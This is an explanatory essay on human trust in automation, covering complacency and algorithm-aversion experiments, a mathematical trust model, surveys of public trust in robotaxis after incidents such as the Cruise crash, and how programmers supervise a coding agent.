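Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When the system's reliability was constant, people who also had other tasks became substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that the busy participants could see the failures but missed them because they were attending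 to the joystick and the fuel. That may be a reasonable way for a busy person to divide their attention, rather than the carelessness that "complacency" implies.

Improving a machine can leave more malfunctions undetected if its supervisor becomes less attentive. For example, if a system catches 87.5% of malfunctions and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the rest, 2.5% get past both. If a better system catches 95% but its supervisor has relaxed and catches only a third of the rest, 3.3% get past both.

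The testers of Anthropic's coding agent also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but that study had no equivalent of the alternating group, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes one known remedy, handing control back to the operator from time to time.

### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

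Operators in these experiments often trusted a machine so much that they missed its failures. In other experiments, people stopped using a machine because they saw it make mistakes, even when the alternative was worse.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer and predicted each business student's percentile rank in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants began by making 15 practice predictions, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups were told the right answers. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within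 five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions in the paid round were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. But people who had seen the model's results, including those who had watched it outperform them, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less willing to use their own predictions.

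The effect appeared again in a task where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the first version of this task, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win. It was significant in a repeat with 1,036 people, but not very large. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

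The first study's figures suggest that seeing errors did not distort people's view of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often they expected each set of predictions to come within five percentiles, and the average pay shows how often they did.

| | Expected by the control group | Expected after seeing both perform | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 47% | 37% | 18% |
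| The participant's own | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People greatly overestimated the model at first, and their estimates became more accurate with experience. Those who had seen both the model's performance and their own estimated that the model was five points ahead of them on average, when it was actually four points ahead. Their trust was better calibrated than the control group's, but they were less willing to use the model. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time.

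Part of the explanation may be that people think a person might not repeat an error, while a fixed formula will keep making the same kind. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That expectation is sensible in general, but human error was almost the same in both rounds of this experiment. Participants who practised alongside the model were off by 26.7 percentiles in the practice round, and participants as a whole were off by 26.6 in the paid round.

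Betting on themselves also cost participants very little, about 40 cents on average in the first study. Some may have been happy to pay that because they found it interesting to use their own judgement. A hospital or an airline making the same choice would give up much more.

### Slight control over the output

The same researchers then looked for a way to keep people using a good model. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 participants predicted high-school students' results on a mathematics test. They could use a model that they had read was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

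Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions, 73% chose it. People who could adjust every prediction changed them by less than five percentiles on average. All the groups that could modify the model's predictions made more accurate forecasts than the group that couldn't, mainly because more people in those groups used the model.

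A later study in the same paper found that how much people were allowed to adjust the model's predictions hardly affected their willingness to use it. Another found that people who could adjust the predictions didn't lose confidence in the model after seeing it err, and that limited adjustments led to better long-run results than unlimited ones.

A company could use this finding to persuade its staff to accept a tool whether or not the tool is good, since the adjustments made people more willing to use the model without making the model itself more accurate. In these studies, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', so relying on it more was an improvement.

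### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people tended to favour advice from algorithms over advice from people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In most of the experiments, the number was an average of many earlier participants' answers, so both descriptions were accurate.

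Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 152 has moved nine pounds out of 20, a weight of 45%.

| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on an algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
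|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Songs' places in the music charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| A person's weight again, with advice from one other participant or an algorithm | 102 | 50% | 35% |

When another 52 people could choose their adviser for the photograph, 39 picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's advice, but people gave the algorithm's advice more weight.

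Even so, people relied too little on the algorithm. In the first experiment, the advice of 163 pounds was only one pound off, but people moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. They undervalued advice from both sources, but undervalued the algorithm's advice less.

The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was people's own estimate rather than someone else's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

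### How the results fit together

The findings on algorithm aversion and appreciation conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Neither did the control groups in *Algorithm Aversion*, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups chose the model more often than the human. So both papers found that people start with a good opinion of algorithms, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose some of it once they see errors.

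Two results don't fit this neatly. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people kept preferring a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, two-thirds of people rejected the unchangeable model without having seen it get anything wrong, though they had read its average error. If that figure put them off, publishing an error rate could have some of the same effect as letting people watch the errors. The study had no group that chose without the figure, so we can't tell whether it did put them off.

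Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence explains several of the other differences. People in *Algorithm Aversion* were more likely to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. In one of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a prediction had to be to earn money. When the target was easier, people's confidence in their own predictions rose from 2.7 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, their confidence in the model hardly changed, and fewer of them chose the model. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment may also have been more confident in their own judgement than lay people were.

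Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. This preference is hard to explain by trust alone and may partly reflect a wish to keep some control.

The participants' different situations can explain why some experiments found aversion and others complacency. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw every error next to the right answer and had no other task. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants were busy with other tasks, and the failures they missed couldn't lower their trust. An office worker who reads every line of an agent's first report may therefore reject the agent over a few small mistakes, while a colleague who approves its reports between meetings may never learn that it makes mistakes.

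### A model of gaining and losing trust

A failure usually lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put this asymmetry into a simple mathematical model. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. Roughly, α measures the weight of a person's good experience with the machine and β the weight of the bad. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

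trust = α / (α + β)

After each task, the person adds an amount s to α for a success or an amount f to β for a failure. People differ in s and f, and in the α and β they start with.

Suppose someone begins with α = 60 and β = 40, so their trust is 0.60. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with s = 20 and f = 50, so a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. After one success, trust rises to 80/120 = 0.67. If the machine then fails, trust falls to 80/170 = 0.47. The table follows two such people through ten tasks in which the machine fails once, at task 2 for one person and at task 9 for the other.

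| After task | Trust with a failure at task 2 | Trust with a failure at task 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | **0.47** | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.71 | **0.71** |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The early failure lowers trust by 20 points and the late one by 14, because by task 9 the person has had more successes to offset it. The first person needs five successes to regain the trust they had before the failure. Yet both people end at the same level, since the model counts successes and failures without regard to their order. In the model, then, an early failure does more damage at the time, but the extra damage is gone once both people have had the same experience overall. Outside the laboratory, however, many people would stop using the machine when their trust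 fell to 0.47 and never see the eight successes that follow.

Some of the asymmetry arises because trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone whose trust is 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 but can lose 0.9. Even if successes and failures count equally (s = f), a failure at that point lowers trust nine times as much as a success raises it. A large drop after a failure therefore doesn't prove that people give failures extra weight. Researchers have to estimate s and f separately to show that, and Guo and Yang found that f was larger than s for most people.

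If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With s = 20 and f = 50, trust settles at 0.78 for a machine that is 90% reliable and at 0.98 for one that is 99% reliable. Although 0.78 is below the first machine's 90% success rate, it isn't necessarily undertrust. A rating on a trust scale isn't an estimate of the success rate, and a person may reasonably rate a machine lower when its failures have serious consequences.

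Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an existing experiment, in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while deciding whether to believe the drones' warnings about threats. The warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for an equation of Lee and Moray's type and 0.14 for a third model called OPTIMo. Guo and Yang had to remove some of the inputs that the other two models normally use, such as how often the operator stepped in, so the comparison may favor their own model.

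The model also failed for some participants. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust rose and fell throughout. Another four of the 39 participants reported almost no trust from beginning to end, whatever the drones did.

A more serious limit is that the model assumes the machine's reliability never changes. After 100 tasks with a machine that is 90% reliable, the person in the example has a trust of about 0.78, and one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. If the machine then broke down completely, it would have to fail 27 times in a row before their trust fell below one half. Most people would surely notice sooner. Companies often replace the AI model behind an agent, so someone who kept judging the agent by its old record, as this formula implies, could trust it far too much or too little after an update.

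### Limits of the experiments

These experiments were short. The drone study took about an hour, and each of the university studies by Dietvorst and colleagues took 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants spent two hours with the gauges, which was long enough for them to become complacent but too short for them to form the habits of someone who uses a machine daily for a year.

Many participants were students or young adults with a few dollars at stake. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and Rovira (2017) warn that results from older research, which often concerned trained operators of complex equipment, may not apply to consumer technology. Logg and colleagues' results with forecasters show that findings from students may not apply to professionals either. Even similar people differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review, considered it difficult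 to predict who will use automation.

Researchers also measured different things. Guo and Yang predicted ratings on a questionnaire, while Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed failures. Muir and Moray found that ratings of trust closely matched people's use of the equipment. The match was looser in *Algorithm Aversion*, where people who expressed equal confidence in the human and the algorithm mostly chose the human.

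The machines in these experiments also failed often enough for people to learn from the failures. The gauge system missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes. By contrast, a passenger who took a five-mile Waymo trip every day would be in an injury crash about once every 800 years on average, at the company's current rate. Passengers can learn from a clumsy turn or a missed address, but they will learn almost nothing about serious crashes from their own rides, so they have to depend on what they hear from others. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and several robots, was inspired by online marketplaces, where buyers can look up the reputation of a seller they have never dealt with.

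## Public trust in driverless cars

Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car, so they judge these cars mainly by what they read and hear. Waymo's injury-crash rate has stayed far below that of human drivers while its mileage has grown very fast, but national surveys show little sign that public trust has risen as this safety record has grown.

### Ten years of surveys

AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles every year since 2016. It asks whether they would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them in it, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. In the first survey, three in four drivers said they would be afraid, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016).

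| Edition | Would trust | Afraid | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 19% | about 75% | 4% |
| Late 2017 | not given | 63% | not given |
| 2018, after two fatal crashes | not given | 73% | not given |
| January 2021 | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| 2022 | 15% | 55% | about 30% |
| 2023 | 9% | 68% | 23% |
| January 2024 | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| January 2025 | 13% | 61% | 26% |

Fear of driverless cars seems to rise quickly after bad news. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier. *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) reported that the share of drivers who were afraid then rose by ten points after several well-known crashes, two of them fatal.

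Comparisons between the fear figures from before and after 2020 are unreliable. The share of drivers who were unsure rose from 4% in Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) to 32% in the January 2021 results from AAA Oregon/Idaho (2021). A jump that large suggests AAA changed the question or the way it offered "unsure" as an answer.

The later editions of AAA's survey look more consistent. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles between July 2021 and December 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car went from 14% to 13%. AAA interviewed 1,010 people for the first figure and 888 drivers for the second (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), so the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

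In the biggest change in those years, fear rose from 55% to 68% and trust fell from 15% to 9% (AAA Oregon/Idaho, 2023; the 15% is Kelley Blue Book's figure for 2022). The margin of error on the difference between two surveys of this size is about six points, so the rise in fear was probably real. The fall in fear from 66% in 2024 to the 61% that My Central Oregon's *AAA* gives for 2025 could be chance.

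AAA doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition of its survey. This is a serious gap because Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its 271 million driverless miles since the January 2025 survey. Other surveys partly fill it. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the index of comfort with fully automated vehicles rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024. It was still 39 in April 2026, when 2,898 vehicle owners took part, although Waymo's mileage had more than quadrupled since the 2024 reading.

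The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the association's research charity, runs a separate survey each summer that asks about 2,000 drivers how much they would trust cars at different levels of automation to avoid a crash. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in fully self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis both fell over the period. Trust rose only for Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's FSD, which a driver has to supervise. Yet the safety evidence is stronger for driverless cars, since a driverless fleet has the best crash record and nobody knows how much FSD adds to safety. People may prefer a car they can overrule, much as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments preferred a model whose forecasts they could adjust.

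The Foundation also received answers from 316 drivers both early in the period and at the end. At first, 107 of them said they would be most comfortable owning a car that drove itself in some or all conditions. By the end, 54 of those drivers had chosen less automation and 27 others had joined the group, leaving 80. Chance alone would not easily produce a net fall this large, although these drivers don't represent the whole country.

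Trust hasn't followed Waymo's record, perhaps partly because the surveys don't cover Waymo specifically. In AAA Oregon/Idaho's *AAA Survey finds Drivers remain Anxious about Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), one driver in ten believed they could already buy a car that would drive while they slept, and three in ten weren't sure. People with such a loose idea of what "self-driving" means could well trust robotaxis less after a Tesla owner's crash. Waymo seems to worry about sharing a reputation with its rivals. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, an executive warns against competitors' designs that depend on a single AI system, though the warning also suits Waymo's commercial interests.

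### People who have ridden in one

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Pew's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Overall, 71% said they would be uncomfortable, with a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports a similar figure for Britain, where 73% were uneasy.

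The 35-point gap doesn't show that riding makes people comfortable, because comfortable people are more likely to ride, and that alone could produce the whole gap. If riding had no effect on anyone's comfort, Pew's figures would mean that about 30% of comfortable people had tried a driverless car, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That is believable, since robotaxis run in only a dozen or so cities and nobody has to take one.

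In a survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, 83% of riders said their opinion of driverless cars had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence that riding has some effect, because riders were asked about changes in their own opinions. But the people who most dreaded riding never did, so the result may not apply to them. A proper test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and survey everyone before and after.

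The two surveys also disagree about how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Pew Research Center (2026) found 5%, while Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that Cox found 18%. Pew asked, "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had taken one trip on holiday might answer no. But 18% of adults would be nearly 50 million people, which seems high for services in so few cities. If Pew's figure is right, riding has hardly affected national opinion, because even if it caused the whole 35-point gap, it would have raised the national share of comfortable people by less than two points.

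A pleasant ride is also poor evidence of safety. If Waymo's cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, a passenger on a five-mile trip would still have only about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being in one, and nearly everyone would get out impressed. Riders learn whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in the right place, and they seem to judge its safety from that. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who had argued in The New York Times for faster adoption, describes an awkward ride that had the opposite effect. His Waymo stopped behind a dumpster and stayed there when the light turned green. Although he knew the crash figures, he found it hard to shake the feeling that the car was broken.

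Living near driverless cars may teach people to judge each company's cars separately. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports a survey by SAVE-US, a group that wants stricter rules, in which 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet Austin also had the largest share of people, 73%, who wanted Tesla's robotaxis off the road until Tesla could show that they were safe. The cities differ in many other ways, but this pattern is what we would expect if people in Austin, where both companies operate, had learned to tell them apart.

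### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. The car didn't detect her underneath, and because Cruise had programmed it to pull over after a collision, it drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. According to Slotkin, the Justice Department charged the company with providing a false record to obstruct the investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility and accepted a $500,000 fine, a compliance programme and three years of federal oversight. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The chief executive and several other leaders resigned, and General Motors later wound the company down.

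Cruise suffered for both the crash and the concealment, and we can only partly separate their effects. The criminal fine was only for the false record. The suspension is harder to attribute, because California had good reason to act on the crash alone. Another driver caused the first impact, but Cruise's software caused the dragging, and every car in the fleet would presumably have done the same. Even if Cruise had been honest, it might have had to stop its cars, at least until it fixed how they pulled over.

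Waymo's history suggests that a company can keep operating after a fatal crash if it reports the crash. Its driverless cars were in two fatal crashes in 2025 and a third in Dallas in August 2026, and it has kept its permits to carry passengers. But no published account blames a Waymo for any of those deaths, so the comparison can't show what would have happened to Cruise if it had told regulators everything.

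The concealment cast doubt on Cruise's safety data in a way the crash couldn't. Regulators can add a crash to the error count and weigh that count against the miles driven. But if a company has left the worst part out of one report, regulators no longer know whether its other reports are complete, and every rate based on them becomes doubtful. In Lee and See's terms, Cruise lost trust based on performance when the crash made people question how well its software drove, and trust based on purpose when the false report made them question its intentions.

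Neither had a visible effect on national opinion. In AAA's next survey, three months after the crash, 66% of drivers were afraid, compared with 68% a year earlier. A survey of that size could have missed a rise of up to about four points, but not a jump like the one in 2023.

Slotkin recommends that robotaxi companies copy the University of Michigan's health system, which in 2001 began telling patients about its errors, explaining them and offering compensation. New claims and lawsuits fell. One hospital system's experience doesn't prove that a robotaxi company would get the same result, but Cruise's experience gives little support for keeping errors from the public.

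### A cat and a power cut

In October 2025, a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a much-loved cat in San Francisco. A Semafor columnist reported calls to take Waymo off the road and guessed that people would have been far less angry with a human driver, which seems likely. Waymo's injury-crash rate excludes the death because no person was hurt.

One cat's death is almost no evidence of how often Waymo's cars kill cats, and there is no good human benchmark for comparison. Waymo had driven between 50 million and 220 million driverless miles by then. If human drivers killed one cat per 100 million miles, they would kill only about 31,000 a year in the United States. The true number is probably much higher, though few drivers report such deaths. So this death is no reason to think that Waymo's cars kill cats more often than human drivers do.

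A single case can still expose a fault that every car shares. If the Waymo failed to detect a small animal close to its wheels, other Waymos might fail to detect one too, or perhaps a crawling child. The Cruise car's failure to sense a woman underneath it was this kind of fault. One death is therefore a good reason to demand an explanation, but not to conclude that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

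People also judged Waymo harshly for an event in which nobody was hurt. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 San Francisco homes and businesses, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in clusters. A city supervisor called for a hearing, although Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without crashing.

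Slotkin notes that crashes with human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day without making the news. Waymo's director of safety science, Trent Victor, told him that the blackout was "an interpretation problem" rather than a performance problem. But a system that needs more human help than it can get in an emergency has performed badly, even if nobody was hurt this time, because a stalled car can block an ambulance.

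### How much safer the cars have to be

In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, a term the survey doesn't quantify. Waymo has 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers. Most people would surely call that significant, so many of these respondents probably don't know the figure or don't believe it.

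People may also be comparing the car with their own driving. Slotkin says that nearly every driver believes they are better than average. If someone thinks she is three times as safe as the average driver and wants a robotaxi to be twice as safe as she is, it would have to be six times as safe as the average driver. Waymo would just miss that threshold.

Most drivers can be safer than average if a few are very dangerous, although Slotkin calls it an illusion when most drivers believe this about themselves. If one driver in ten causes half of all crashes and the other nine are equally safe, each of those nine is 1.8 times as safe as the average. People do overestimate how much better than average they are, and a citywide crash rate can't correct that.

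In a 2026 poll that hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes, 32% said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Some of them may be worried about drivers' jobs, a concern that better crash figures wouldn't address. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, San Diego, analysed answers from 4,631 adults and found that about 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect lost jobs and greater inequality.

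The threshold also depends on what the car is carrying. In JD Power's survey, 54% of respondents expressed high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% expressed high trust in one to transport children. The car's error rate is the same on both trips, so the difference reasonably reflects how much worse an error could be with children in the car.

We learn less from these surveys about blame, particularly when the automated car did nothing wrong. The three serious crashes in Waymo's count seem to include one that Slotkin describes, in which a driver fleeing the police ran a red light and hit two cars, one of them a Waymo, before seriously injuring a pedestrian. Slotkin suggests that we forgive human errors out of empathy but see a machine's error as the result of a bad corporate decision. This may explain some of the anger at Cruise. To find out whether people also blame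 an automated car when another driver hits it, researchers would have to describe identical crashes and vary only whether a person or a machine was driving the car that was hit.

### Whether the higher standard is fair

Slotkin argues that holding machines to a higher standard leads to more deaths. In a New York Times article that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. About 39,000 people a year die on American roads. RAND's 2017 case against waiting for near-perfect cars supports the same conclusion.

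*Driving Intelligence*, a forthcoming book, uses the same comparison to make an opposing argument. One of its authors says that regulators would halt a drug trial that had killed so many people, and that a drug company couldn't excuse the deaths by saying that cancer would have killed some patients anyway. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that this gets trials wrong, because doctors stop a trial when patients on the drug do worse than patients without it. That decision depends on how many deaths would have happened anyway.

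The comparison with a drug trial raises a better objection about consent, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, never agreed to share the street with a robotaxi. In a poll commissioned by a safety campaign and reported in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 81% of people were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Human drivers also put pedestrians at risk, and Waymo's figures suggest that risk is greater. Still, most pedestrians benefit from human driving in some way, and it is fair to ask a company that earns money from a new risk to show more than that it is no worse than the old one.

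Driverless cars also make less familiar errors than human drivers do. People have some idea of when a human driver is likely to be dangerous, such as late at night outside a bar, and can take more care then. They have no such sense of when a robotaxi might drive into wet concrete, as one Waymo did. An unfamiliar error can therefore be harder to avoid than a familiar one, even if it is rarer.

The strongest reason for a higher standard is that one company controls every car in the fleet. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, human drivers would kill between two and three people a year, based on the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so the present fleet can save roughly that many lives at most. If there were a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that killed 300 people, it would add an expected three deaths a year, and the fleet would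 on average save nobody overall. The 1% and 300 figures are invented, but the crash record can't rule them out because it covers no such update.

The same arithmetic weakens Slotkin's claim that distrust is already causing many deaths. At the fleet's present size, a year's delay would lead to two or three more deaths. RAND argues that a delay now could lead to far more later if it postponed the growth of a much larger fleet. But Waymo's mileage has grown more than fivefold in 18 months while public trust has barely changed, so distrust doesn't seem to have slowed that growth much so far.

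Holding driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers makes sense as long as a better machine can meet it. Regulators can reasonably require several times fewer injuries than human drivers cause, along with honest reports and protection against faulty updates. Requiring that a car never kill anyone would keep human drivers, who are more dangerous, on the road indefinitely.

### Permission in steps

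Regulators can also limit the risk by granting permission gradually. In California, a company first tests its cars with a person at the wheel and then without one, and it needs further permits before it can charge passengers. It can then ask to expand to new cities and kinds of road. Each step provides evidence for the next, and if the cars are dangerous, fewer people are exposed to harm than if the cars had been allowed everywhere at once.

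Early steps can reveal only common errors. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash to show that its injury-crash rate was no higher than that of Phoenix's drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take far more miles than any company drives in testing. A regulator therefore has to approve paid rides before anyone can know how often the cars kill people.

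Texas requires much less evidence. Under a 2025 law, companies need authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, but FOX 7 Austin reports that they can certify themselves by stating in writing that their cars can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can reach a safe state if the system fails. This process relies heavily on the companies' honesty, which Cruise's report put in doubt.

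A company can also lose permission in steps, as Waymo did in 2026. In April, an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio, and the company updated the software on every car. By June it had also recalled the fleet's software and suspended highway driving, after several cars entered sections closed for construction. It later resumed freeway service, but its cars made the same kind of error again in the autumn. In November, California barred them from freeways because of errors that aren't included in the crash rate.

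California barred Waymo only from freeways, where the errors had occurred, and let it continue on city streets, where its record is good. That is much closer to calibrated trust than the public's single judgment of "self-driving vehicles". The second failure should also make regulators more cautious about the next repair. After the June recall, Waymo could say it had fixed the problem, but now it will need to show the fix works in closed lanes before it carries passengers there.

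The national surveys all came before the November ban, so nobody yet knows how it affected public trust. Strict regulation might even increase trust. In the Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety poll, 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless cars. The group campaigns for such requirements, and people are poor at predicting what would change their minds, but repeating the survey after a state adopts them would be a fairly easy way to check.

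## Programmers' trust in coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents know them far better than most people know robotaxis. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. They see many of its mistakes and decide for themselves how closely to supervise it. The company's logs of those decisions measure reliance, while programmers report their trust in surveys.

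### How supervision changes with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could turn on automatic approval, which let the agent work without asking, and could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often new and experienced users did each. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

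Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise the agent differently rather than less. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

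Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the company used Claude to judge which tasks were hardest and whether the agent had succeeded.

Staff interventions can fall while customer interruptions rise because the first are measured per session and the second as a share of turns. For example, if sessions went from 60 turns to 30 longer ones (hypothetical numbers), a fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session would be a rise from 9% to 11% of turns. Anthropic may also define an intervention more broadly than an interruption.

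### Other explanations for the change

The customer figures compare new users with people who kept using the tool, and cautious users may have given it up. Suppose 80 of 100 new users always approve by hand and 20 always approve automatically. If 50 of the cautious users leave, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically, so their share rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

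This could be a large effect, because few people can have reached 750 sessions. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out 152 days later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People so keen on the agent may have been willing to let it run from the start.

Default settings probably explain some of the rise too. Everyone began with manual approval, so people who never wanted it would still have used it until they found the setting to turn it off, as Anthropic acknowledges. In August 2026 the company made automatic checking the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Beginners will now approve far fewer actions by hand, whether or not they trust the agent more.

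The shift towards automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. The shift from 20% to 40% automatic sessions could raise interruptions from 5% to 9% on its own only if people interrupted 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones. This calculation assumes that both rates stay fixed and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. A gap that wide seems implausible, so experienced users probably also differ in other ways. Anthropic suggests that they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

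Someone who has approved thousands of harmless actions may also turn off the approval prompts because they are tired of clicking, without having formed any view of how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Whether people who watch catch mistakes

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people catch more mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons people interrupted, and found that in 32% of interruptions they were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other times, they had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

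The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less generous view of the rise in interventions. It says experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. These users still do not intervene in 91% of turns.

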